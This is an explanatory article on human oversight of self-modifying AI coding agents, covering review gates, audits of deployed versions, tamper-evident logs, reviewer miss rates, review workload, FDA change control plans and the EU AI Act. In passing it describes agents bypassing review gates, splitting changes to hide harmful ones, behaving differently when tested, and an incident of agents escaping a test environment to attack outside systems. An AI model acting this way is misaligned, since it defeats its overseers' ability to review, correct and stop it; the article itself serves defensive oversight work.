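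Blocking changes until a human approves them also delays repairs. If an agent proposes a repair at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody reviews it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the faulty version runs for another 64 hours. An on-call reviewer can shorten the wait, and a stop control can shut down the faulty version in the meantime.

A gate can also be so strict that legitimate work fails. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a control program that accepts each step of a coding task only if the identifiers of the task, the code and the report all match. Under a 30-minute limit, none of 19 runs completed the whole procedure. Seven still produced a correct repair, compared with 14 of 20 for an ordinary coding agent.

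In eight of the 19 runs, the obstacle was a report that didn't match the code it described or was in the wrong form. Language models had to copy digests and other identifiers into strict forms, and small errors blocked otherwise usable work. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should fill in such fields, which would make the check easier to pass while keeping it strict. They shortened the study after seeing interim results and call it exploratory. They also didn't measure how often the program accepted invalid evidence, so the study doesn't show how much the strict check improved safety.

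Technical overhead matters much less for deployments. Xu's full configuration ran about a seventh as fast as the one without safeguards, but still handled three actions per second on the slower computer.

### Comparing what is running with what was approved

Tests on a copy can't show what has happened on the live system, so an auditor also needs a list of all running versions. This list must come from the infrastructure (the computers and cloud services that run the agent) rather than from the agent, which may be mistaken about its version or may be the product of a bypass. *Loop Engineering* (2026) recommends taking evidence from a system other than the one that started the action, for example by reading the version's identity after a deployment request.

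The auditor computes the digest of each running version and looks for a matching approval. The approval must come from an authorized reviewer, precede the start of the version and still have been valid at that moment. The evidence behind it must refer to the same digest. Here is a made-up audit of four versions:

| Digest | Started | Approval on file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a41f | 3 March, 10:00 | Reviewer A, 3 March, 09:20, with tests of a41f | Valid |
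| 7c02 | 4 March, 14:00 | Reviewer B, 4 March, 16:30, with tests of 7c02 | Approved too late |
| 55b0 | 6 March, 09:00 | Reviewer A, 6 March, 08:15, with tests of 55af | Evidence belongs to another version |
| d9e8 | 7 March, 11:00 | None | No approval |

The auditor needs both a list of the versions running now and the infrastructure's history of every version that started, because the list alone would miss a version that ran for ten minutes yesterday. The agent must not be able to edit that history.

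### Evidence for the wrong version

The tests for 55b0 ran on a different version, though the tests themselves may have been good. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists this mismatch as one way genuine evidence can fail to support a decision.

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that treats "tested" and "reviewed" as claims until a program has verified the evidence. The evidence must be fresh and apply to the current source code. If the agent edits the code after a test, the test must run again.

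The preprint's main experiment measured how often an agent's working loop amplified a hidden failure, meaning work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. With faults injected, this happened in 31 of 1,800 runs of an ordinary loop and in 2 of 1,800 with the evidence gate. A loop with a reviewer but no enforced gate had 14 such failures, which suggests that a review helps more when the work can't continue without it. The preprint covers one family of models and 24 tasks. Valid evidence also doesn't prove that the code is correct.

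Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often evidence is missing in everyday work. They analysed 45 sessions in which one developer used a coding agent, and counted an episode as unverified if no independent check ran after the last code edit. Their classifier labelled 25.1% of 893 code-editing episodes as unverified. In a manual audit, 25 of 30 episodes with that label really were unverified, as was one of 30 that the classifier had labelled as verified. The corrected estimate is therefore:

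**0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 23.4%**

The 95% confidence interval runs from 17.1% to 35.7%. Of the tasks the agent marked as complete after editing files, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the claim of completion. The developer may have tested some changes by hand, which the logs wouldn't show. But the classifier recorded only that a check had run, so it also counted failed checks as verification. The figures come from one person's work, but they show why an auditor shouldn't accept an agent's claim of completion as evidence.

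### Tamper-evident logs

An audit is only as good as its records. In a hash-chained log, each entry carries a digest computed from its own contents and the digest of the entry before it:

**h(i) = H( h(i−1), entry i )**

Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone changes the date of the approval in entry 40. That entry's digest no longer matches its contents. Correcting the digest breaks the link to entry 41, and so on to the end of the log. Khan and K S changed one event in the middle of a real log with 42,398 events, and the program detected the change. Checking the whole chain took about a third of a second.

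Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every digest from the altered entry onwards, so the chain will still look valid. Deleting the last ten entries also leaves a valid chain. A secret key helps, but Xu, whose log used one, points out that it doesn't protect against whoever controls the key. The operator should therefore regularly send the latest digest and the number of entries to a separate system that neither the agent nor the gate's administrators can alter. If this happens every hour, a forger can change only the entries made since the last copy without being detected.

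Even an unaltered log can omit a deployment or contain a false approval, and the chain can't detect either. Only the comparison with the infrastructure will reveal an unrecorded deployment. The auditor may discover a false approval by asking the reviewers to confirm their decisions. Khan and K S also warn that nobody can later reconstruct evidence that the system didn't save at the time, so the logging has to work before the agent makes its first change.

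A log can open a bypass path if it contains the deployment credential and an agent can read it. In the 45 sessions, 1,326 raw records contained text that looked like a password or access key. The software should remove such text before saving the entry.

### How much a sample can show

An auditor who can't check every deployment may check a random sample. Suppose a share p of all deployments bypassed the gate. The chance that 300 randomly chosen deployments include none of them is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

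**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%**

If an auditor checks 300 deployments and finds no bypass, the bypass rate is probably below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 deployments with no bypass.

A 1% bypass rate would mean 100 bypasses among 10,000 deployments. If there were only ten, a sample of 300 deployments would miss all of them about 74% of the time. If there were only one, the sample would miss it 97% of the time, and one bypass could be enough to put an unreviewed agent into service.

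The auditor has to draw the sample from the infrastructure's list of deployments, because a sample drawn from the approval records would miss any deployment that had no approval.

Full reconciliation is better wherever the records allow it, because a program can compare 10,000 digests with the approvals on file in seconds. Sampling remains useful for questions that a person has to investigate, such as whether a reviewer made the decision recorded under their name. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every bypass in the sample. The operator can test this by planting a few false records without telling the auditor. If the auditor finds only three out of four, the limit for a clean sample of 300 rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

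## Studies of whether human reviewers catch bad changes

An audit can confirm that a person approved every running version, but not that the person noticed what was wrong with it. Suppose a fraction b of harmful changes bypasses review, and reviewers miss a fraction m of the rest. The share of harmful changes that goes into service is then:

**b + (1 − b)m**

In a hypothetical system where 1% of harmful changes bypass review and reviewers miss 30% of the rest, 30.7% of harmful changes go into service. Closing every bypass lowers this to 30%. Halving the miss rate while the bypasses stay open lowers it to about 15.9%.

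Bypasses still matter because b can rise. An agent that finds a bypass can send every later change through it, and once b gets close to 100%, the reviewers' skill makes little difference.

The studies below measure something like m in ordinary code review and in the approval of single actions. None had people review an agent's changes to itself, so their numbers are only a rough guide.

### Faults that reviewers overlook

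*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an online experiment in which developers reviewed a code change that contained security flaws. The researchers introduced themselves only as people looking for ways to improve code review. Participants could find the flaws and work out how to exploit them from the code they were shown. Afterwards, the researchers asked those who had missed the vulnerability to look again. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability, but many more found it once they knew it was there. They had the necessary knowledge but hadn't been looking for that kind of fault.

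In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) studied 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the change. A review gate could apply this with little effort by asking a specific question, such as whether the change weakens a permission or a test, but reviewers might then pay less attention to everything else.

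Reviewers also respond to information about the author. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, producing 1,788 reviews. Randomly assigned labels described the author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when the author was labeled very senior, though the differences were modest, at roughly 0.12 to 0.18 on a standardized scale. The AI label had no detectable effect.

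Reviewers might have the same bias in favor of an agent with a long record of good changes, which is a reason not to show its past approval rate on the review screen. The AI label's lack of effect is harder to generalize to changes written by an agent, because the label named a human author who had used AI, and 97.8% of the participants generated code with AI themselves.

Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on those, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. They measured ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found.

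**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for its effects by planting 48 issues in small Java and Python programs. Their 29 developers completed 72 reviews, working without help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that named every planted issue and that the researchers presented as automatically generated.

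Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points in their final reviews. Developers given an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned, while those without one looked in more varied places. With GPT-4's review, developers found more minor issues, but the number of serious issues they found did not increase. Neither kind of AI review saved time, because developers still had to check each point against the code.

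GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably find more of the serious issues. But reviewers' attention narrowed in the same way even when the review they read was perfect, so if a better model misses an important fault, the person reading its review is likely to miss it too.

### Approving one action after another

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

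Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so this figure doesn't show how often users miss dangerous ones. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

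143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which the company was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace, and the testers worked in a special environment where they had little to lose. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline over a session, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain a miss rate of 86% for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

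A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In the formula, too many requests can raise b as well as m.

Asking reviewers for approval less often doesn't by itself stop bad actions from getting through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed each action separately and let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the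 excessive actions went through.

In this group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that the agent carried out. The conditions differed in several ways, so Yan can't attribute the weaker protection to any one feature. The result does count against the theory that people decide well as long as the software asks them less often.

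A deployment review may work better than a permission prompt because it covers a whole change with a stated purpose. Users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent submits, compared with 3% of its permission requests. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate is stronger evidence that users engage with plans than that they catch bad ones.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that teams treat code review and action approval as separate checks. This is essential for a self-modifying agent, because someone can approve every command that builds a new version without reviewing the version itself.

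### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when AI increases the number of changes. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI.

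By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a factor of 1.46.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

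| Measure | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all the additional human reviews left no record of what the reviewer had examined. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that reviewers became careless.

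At the end, 32% of pull requests had no human review. If harmful changes were as likely as others to skip review, b would be 32%, and with the illustrative miss rate of 30%, 52.4% of harmful changes would go through. The company hadn't promised to review everything, but the example shows how an organization can stop reviewing many of its changes without anyone deciding to abolish review.

The problem was the number of AI-written changes. Individually, they received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, where many projects do not formally require review, received none. AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

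The company's merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also declined a little. Neither figure proves that the lost reviews were unnecessary.

A revert only happens if someone notices the fault and chooses to remove the change instead of repairing it, so less scrutiny could lower the revert rate by leaving more faults undiscovered. The revert rate also falls when pull requests grow faster than reverts. Here, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times. He and colleagues couldn't determine whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones, although developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

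The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out defects, incidents or maintenance costs that these measures miss. The most worrying changes in a self-modifying agent are the kind these measures would miss. A weakened safeguard may cause no visible failure for months, and until then nobody has a reason to revert the change.

### How much there is to review

AI companies face the same pressure when they develop their next models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have more code to read whether or not it is productive.

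In September, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. All these figures are Anthropic's own, and they cover much more than changes to Claude. They indicate how much work people supervise but don't measure how closely people examine it.

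Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated reviewer at Anthropic now reads every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Reviewers can quickly run out of time when an agent proposes many changes. If it makes 120 proposals a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take 40 hours a day, enough to occupy five people for eight hours each. Reviews can also take longer than 20 minutes. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers spent more than 50 hours on 72 reviews of programs 75 to 528 lines long, an average of about 40 minutes per review.

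Suppose the team has only 30 hours. It reviews 90 proposals a day, and the queue grows by 30. After 20 working days, 600 proposals are waiting, and a new one waits almost seven days. By then the agent may have changed since the proposal was written and tested, so the proposal would need new tests and perhaps a new review.

Exactly 40 hours would not be enough either, because proposals don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average number of proposals waiting or under review is:

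**u / (1 − u)**

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. At 80%, the average is four proposals, at 95% it is 19, and at 99% it is 99. At 100%, the queue has no stable length. A team with 40 hours of reviews therefore needs about 50 hours of capacity.

A team that can't keep up may review faster. At 15 minutes per proposal, 30 hours are enough for all 120, and the queue stops growing, but m gets worse and no dashboard shows it. The team may also let some changes skip review. The company that He and colleagues studied kept pace largely by routing work around its human reviewers.

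Making the agent wait is safer. An operator can limit the number of open proposals, so the agent must withdraw one before submitting another. The agent improves more slowly, but the time for each review stays the same.

### Five remedies compared

The table applies five common remedies to the example of 120 proposals a day. The assumptions are illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumption | Reviewer-hours a day |
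|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes for each proposal | 40 |
| Smaller changes | Each proposal becomes two, and 5 of the 20 minutes go into background reading that both halves need | 50 |
| Tiers by consequence | 30 proposals get 20 minutes and 90 get 5 minutes | 17.5 |
| Two reviewers | Two people review every proposal | 80 |
| Seeded faults | Six planted proposals a day | 42 |
| AI-written summaries | No time saved, as in the experiment with GPT-4 | 40 |

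Smaller changes are easier to read, but the evidence that they help reviewers catch faults is weak. At the company in the field study, pull requests got larger while written comments became rarer. Reviewers' workload and the use of automated review changed at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of size. The experiments with planted faults didn't test size or time pressure.

Splitting changes also makes it easier to hide a harmful one. One proposal might add a setting that skips a safety test but leave it switched off. A second proposal, a week later, might switch on several settings, including that one. Each would look harmless to a reviewer who saw only that proposal, which is another reason to compare every candidate with a fixed reference version.

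**Tiers by consequence** save the most time. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a scheme that always blocks some actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Huang and Zhou propose the scheme without measuring its effect, and they point out that it depends entirely on accurate sorting. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", which suggests that people are also reluctant to commit to tiers in advance.

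An "allow" tier would exempt some changes from the review gate, and exemptions of this kind make review by exception hard to verify. A change's tier can instead determine how long the review takes and how many people take part, so that every change still needs approval. However, five minutes may not be enough for a reviewer to notice that a change is in the wrong tier. Even Anthropic, which argues for automated approval, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

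**Two reviewers** who each independently miss 30% of harmful changes would together miss 9%. In theory, this reduces the miss rate m more than any other remedy, but it takes twice as much reviewer time. An operator could reserve the second review for the 30 most consequential proposals, which would bring the total review time in the example to 50 hours.

The gain from adding a reviewer depends on how good that reviewer is. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers missed 910 dangerous commands, the automated check missed 116, and both missed 110. Independent errors would have produced about 100 joint misses, so the two sets of errors were close to independent. Yet adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers rejected so few.

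An AI model is a cheaper second reviewer, but *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that AI authors and AI reviewers may fail in the same ways if they rely on related models. The paper's dataset could not show how often this happens. In one configuration tested in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), the model Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, although 16 of its reviews named the defect. The model may have treated the missing behaviour as outside the task. Software that reads only the verdict would discard the description of the defect, so a person should see the comments too.

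**Seeded faults** are harmful-looking proposals that the operator mixes in with the real ones to find out how many the reviewers catch. They don't reduce the workload, but they are the only remedy on the list that measures m. An operator who seeds six a day has 60 after two working weeks. If reviewers miss 18 of them, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 43%. That is imprecise, but good enough to reveal a miss rate like the one in Anthropic's study. The operator can also compare the first review of the day with the last and limit shift length accordingly.

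The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. If those are obvious, it overstates how well reviewers perform, and reviewers may also learn to recognize the operator's style. Knowing that some proposals contain planted faults might make reviewers more attentive, as the instruction to look for security flaws did, but that experiment covered a single review rather than months of routine. A reviewer who misses a planted fault approves it, so the gate must keep a list of digests of the versions with planted faults, hidden from the reviewers, and refuse to deploy those versions whatever the reviewers decide.

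*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to start from an AI-generated review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They saw promise in summaries of complicated changes but worried about false alarms and trust. Their preference for AI-generated reviews doesn't show that they catch more problems with them, and the experiment with planted issues found no improvement for serious ones.

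A wrong summary can also mislead everyone who relies on it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI tool that links a small change to the wrong issue. If the developer who wrote the change accepts the link without checking, later tools summarize the change in the wrong context and may pick a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

Changing the order in which reviewers see information may help them catch bad changes. In the randomized trials in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when AI-generated patches were shown, because reviewers felt obliged to check those too. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the patches and let reviewers choose whether to open them. The trials did not measure accuracy, but a gate could similarly hide the AI summary until reviewers have recorded their own findings, which would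 keep it from influencing their first reading.

The summary should never come from the agent that proposed the change, because that agent would control what the reviewer notices. Ordinary software can produce the most important part without any model, by listing the files, permissions and tests that differ between the old and new versions.

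## Rules that approve a range of changes in advance

Reviewers who can't keep up with an agent's proposals could approve a limited set of future changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. They would then review only changes outside the set. The United States already regulates some medical devices this way. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

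### What a plan must contain

The legal basis is a section that Congress added to Title 21 (Food and Drugs) of the U.S. Code in December 2022. It covers all kinds of devices, not just those with AI. FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get an inadequate device authorized by promising to improve it. FDA may also require the plan to include performance requirements and specify whom the manufacturer will notify if a changed device doesn't work as intended.

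The current guidance for AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. The agency explained them in a webinar on the previous version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025):

- **Description of modifications.** This lists each planned change and specifies whether it will happen manually or automatically, and on all devices or only some.
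- **Modification protocol.** For each change, this sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It includes the criteria for accepting the result.
- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

A plan is optional and covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Each change must be specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use. For example, a manufacturer might retrain a model on more data of the same type, let it accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt it to a subgroup of the original patients. FDA advises manufacturers to include only a few changes in a plan.

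Automatic changes come closest to self-modification. FDA does not exclude them, but it considers them more complex and suggests that the plan set clear boundaries for them.

The manufacturer decides whether a finished change is inside the plan by checking that the plan lists the change and that the change followed the planned methods and met the performance limits. If so, the manufacturer records the change and its analysis in its quality system and releases the update. FDA doesn't review the modified device again.

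The manufacturer can't widen the plan on its own, because a change to the plan generally needs a new submission. FDA's authorization letter identifies the plan by title and version number, and the plan applies only to the version of the device that FDA authorized with it. A self-modifying agent likewise must not be able to widen its own range of pre-approved changes without a new approval.

### A retrained model inside and outside its limits

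One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to work faster. The plan permits this as long as sensitivity (the share of real cases the model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels.

The first and last rows of the table are FDA's own scenarios. The two in between apply its rules to variations on them.

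| Change | Inside the plan? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining by the planned method makes the model 20% faster and equally accurate | Yes | The manufacturer records the change and releases it |
| Retraining makes the model faster, but sensitivity falls below the limit | No, it fails a criterion | Probably a new submission |
| Retraining gives good results, but the manufacturer collected the images in a different way | No, it departs from the method | Probably a new submission |
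| A new version works with a different dose of the imaging drug | No, the plan doesn't mention it | A new submission before release |

Good test results are not enough in the third case, because FDA approved the method as well as the limits.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update under such a plan. The updated program, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from CT scans. Version 2 added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the program falls back on version 1.

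The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the plan required only evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse. For sensitivity, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed.

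Ten points is a generous margin for a program with a sensitivity of 41%, because a version that only just met it would detect about a quarter fewer patients. The study that supported the original authorization also used the same 300 patients. Reusing them makes the comparison fair, but if developers judge every update on the same patients, they may gradually select changes that suit those patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, acknowledge that this was not an independent validation.

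### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) in a sample from 2024. In both samples, most manufacturers still relied on ordinary submissions, and Dabek and colleagues could not determine why.

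Researchers found all four elements they looked for, including a way to notify users, in 72% of the plans. Under the other plans, an outsider would struggle to check whether an update had stayed within its limits.

Uptake doesn't show whether the approach is safe. None of these sources reports how often manufacturers misjudge whether a change falls within a plan, and an operator would need that figure most before copying the approach.

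### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended this year. Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider's initial conformity assessment, which determines whether the system meets the Act's requirements, did not foresee or plan the change.
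- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation are exempt.

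The Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy", or might name the data, method and limits, as an FDA plan does. Until standards settle this, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as substantial if it changes clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation.

Khan and Saeed apply this to a hypothetical medical triage system built on another company's model. That company retrains its model, and the system starts to rank patients differently even though its own provider has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed call for a new assessment and a return to the last validated version until the assessment is complete. An operator whose agent runs on an outside model faces the same problem, and can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers it.

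Article 14, on human oversight, requires high-risk systems to have mechanisms that let people understand, question, override or suspend the system's decisions where necessary. These powers apply to a system in use and don't make a person's approval a condition of deploying the next version, so they are more like monitoring and a stop button than a review gate. The studies of automation bias suggest that people may also fail to use them.

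The Act's duties on reassessment, human oversight, risk management, logging and monitoring after release apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices, or because its use is on a list that includes assessing emergency calls. An agent doesn't become high-risk just because it can rewrite its own code. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that puts an agent to work internally can't rely on this exemption, because "putting into service" includes a provider's own use.

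None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

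The European Commission may also limit the duties for products. A new Article 2(13) requires it to specify by August 2027 which duties it can limit because other product laws protect people at least as well. The provisions it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 43.

### What advance approval changes in a review gate

The rule for a review gate required a person to approve each version before its deployment. With a plan P, the rule becomes:

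**G( deploy(v) → ( O approve(v) ∨ ( O approve(P) ∧ inside(v, P) ) ) )**

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A version can now go into service if a person approved it, or if a person approved the plan and the version is inside it. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether inside(v, P) is true.

Checking a change against the plan is easy if the plan lists every permitted version. In the earlier example of 12 instruction texts and 60 timeouts, people could approve all 720 versions and store their digests. The gate would only have to look up a digest, and the original rule would still hold. The check is harder if the plan describes versions by their behaviour, as in "any retrained model that is at least as accurate". Nobody has seen these versions, and the gate depends on tests to recognize them. The tests, their data and the program that applies the limits then become part of the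 trusted computing base.

Approving a range of changes in advance could save reviewers a lot of time. If each review takes 20 minutes and 90 of an agent's 120 daily proposals fall within an approved plan, reviewers need 10 hours a day instead of 40. They also have to state their limits before any finished change is waiting for release. A reviewer who decides case by case may accept a slightly larger loss of accuracy each time without noticing.

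But a mistake in the plan can do more damage than a mistake in a single review. Suppose the plan permits any edit to a tool's description because reviewers didn't consider that a description can instruct the agent to skip a test. Every edit that adds such an instruction would then go through without review. Reviewers who checked each edit and missed 30% of the harmful ones would still stop the rest.

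**Small changes can add up.** If the manufacturer compared each version of Fibresolve only with the one before, two updates that each lost 10 points of sensitivity could take it from 41% to 21%. Its plan guards against this by also requiring every version to meet the original study's endpoints, which were a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The second update would therefore fail.

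In the US, a manufacturer can get some new devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. The law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version that FDA authorized, not one that has since changed under a plan. Otherwise, a series of devices could drift further from anything FDA had reviewed. This rule doesn't limit drift within a single plan.

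Combinations of changes are harder to control. FDA recommends comparing the original device with versions that each contain one change, and discussing the combined effect of all the changes. Five optional changes produce 32 possible versions, 26 of which combine two or more changes. The Self-Healing Harness showed that rules that pass individually can coincide with a decline when many are active together, so discussing the combined effect is a weak substitute for testing the combination that will run.

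The earlier precautions still apply to a self-modifying agent with a plan: changes to permissions, evaluators and the gate always go to a person, and the operator compares every candidate with a fixed reference version. An operator could also:

- Define the range by files and permitted values where possible.
- Send a change to a person if it isn't clear whether it is inside the range.
- End the plan after a set number of changes or a set time, so that a person has to review the accumulated result.
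- Record the digests of the plan and the version with every deployment, so that an auditor can repeat the check.

### When people can no longer observe and intervene

All these rules depend on people still being able to judge a system and stop it. An October 2026 article in the National Law Review argues that this assumption may not hold in the next phase of AI development. Its main example is an incident in which AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems. The developer didn't notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack.

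The argument is that oversight works only if the people in charge understand the system, tests show how it will behave in use, and someone can decide to intervene before it is too late. Agents make the first two conditions harder to meet because they can act in unexpected ways and may behave differently when they detect a test. Self-improvement makes the third harder to meet because the current system may make the most important decisions about its successor.

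A predetermined plan is a partial answer, because people set the limits before the agent starts making changes. But it relies on tests even more than individual review does. If an agent can recognize the plan's tests, it may pass them and behave differently afterwards.

The article proposes borrowing from financial regulation. Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, are responsible for their automated systems and must name the people who supervise those systems. A company could make a senior person answerable for a highly autonomous AI system, and that person would need the authority to pause it and enough knowledge to recognize when to do so. Written procedures would specify how the company monitors the system, which activity goes to a human reviewer and who that reviewer is. The requirements would grow with the system's autonomy, whatever its business purpose, so they could cover a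 self-modifying coding agent that the EU AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk.

A named supervisor has a personal reason to find out whether the gate works and to ask for more reviewers if the queue grows. But the article gives no measurements of how well such supervision works in finance, and accountability doesn't help a supervisor spot a fault in the 90th proposal of the day. Brokers' supervisors also oversee software that people usually write and update, so their experience may not carry over to a system that changes itself.

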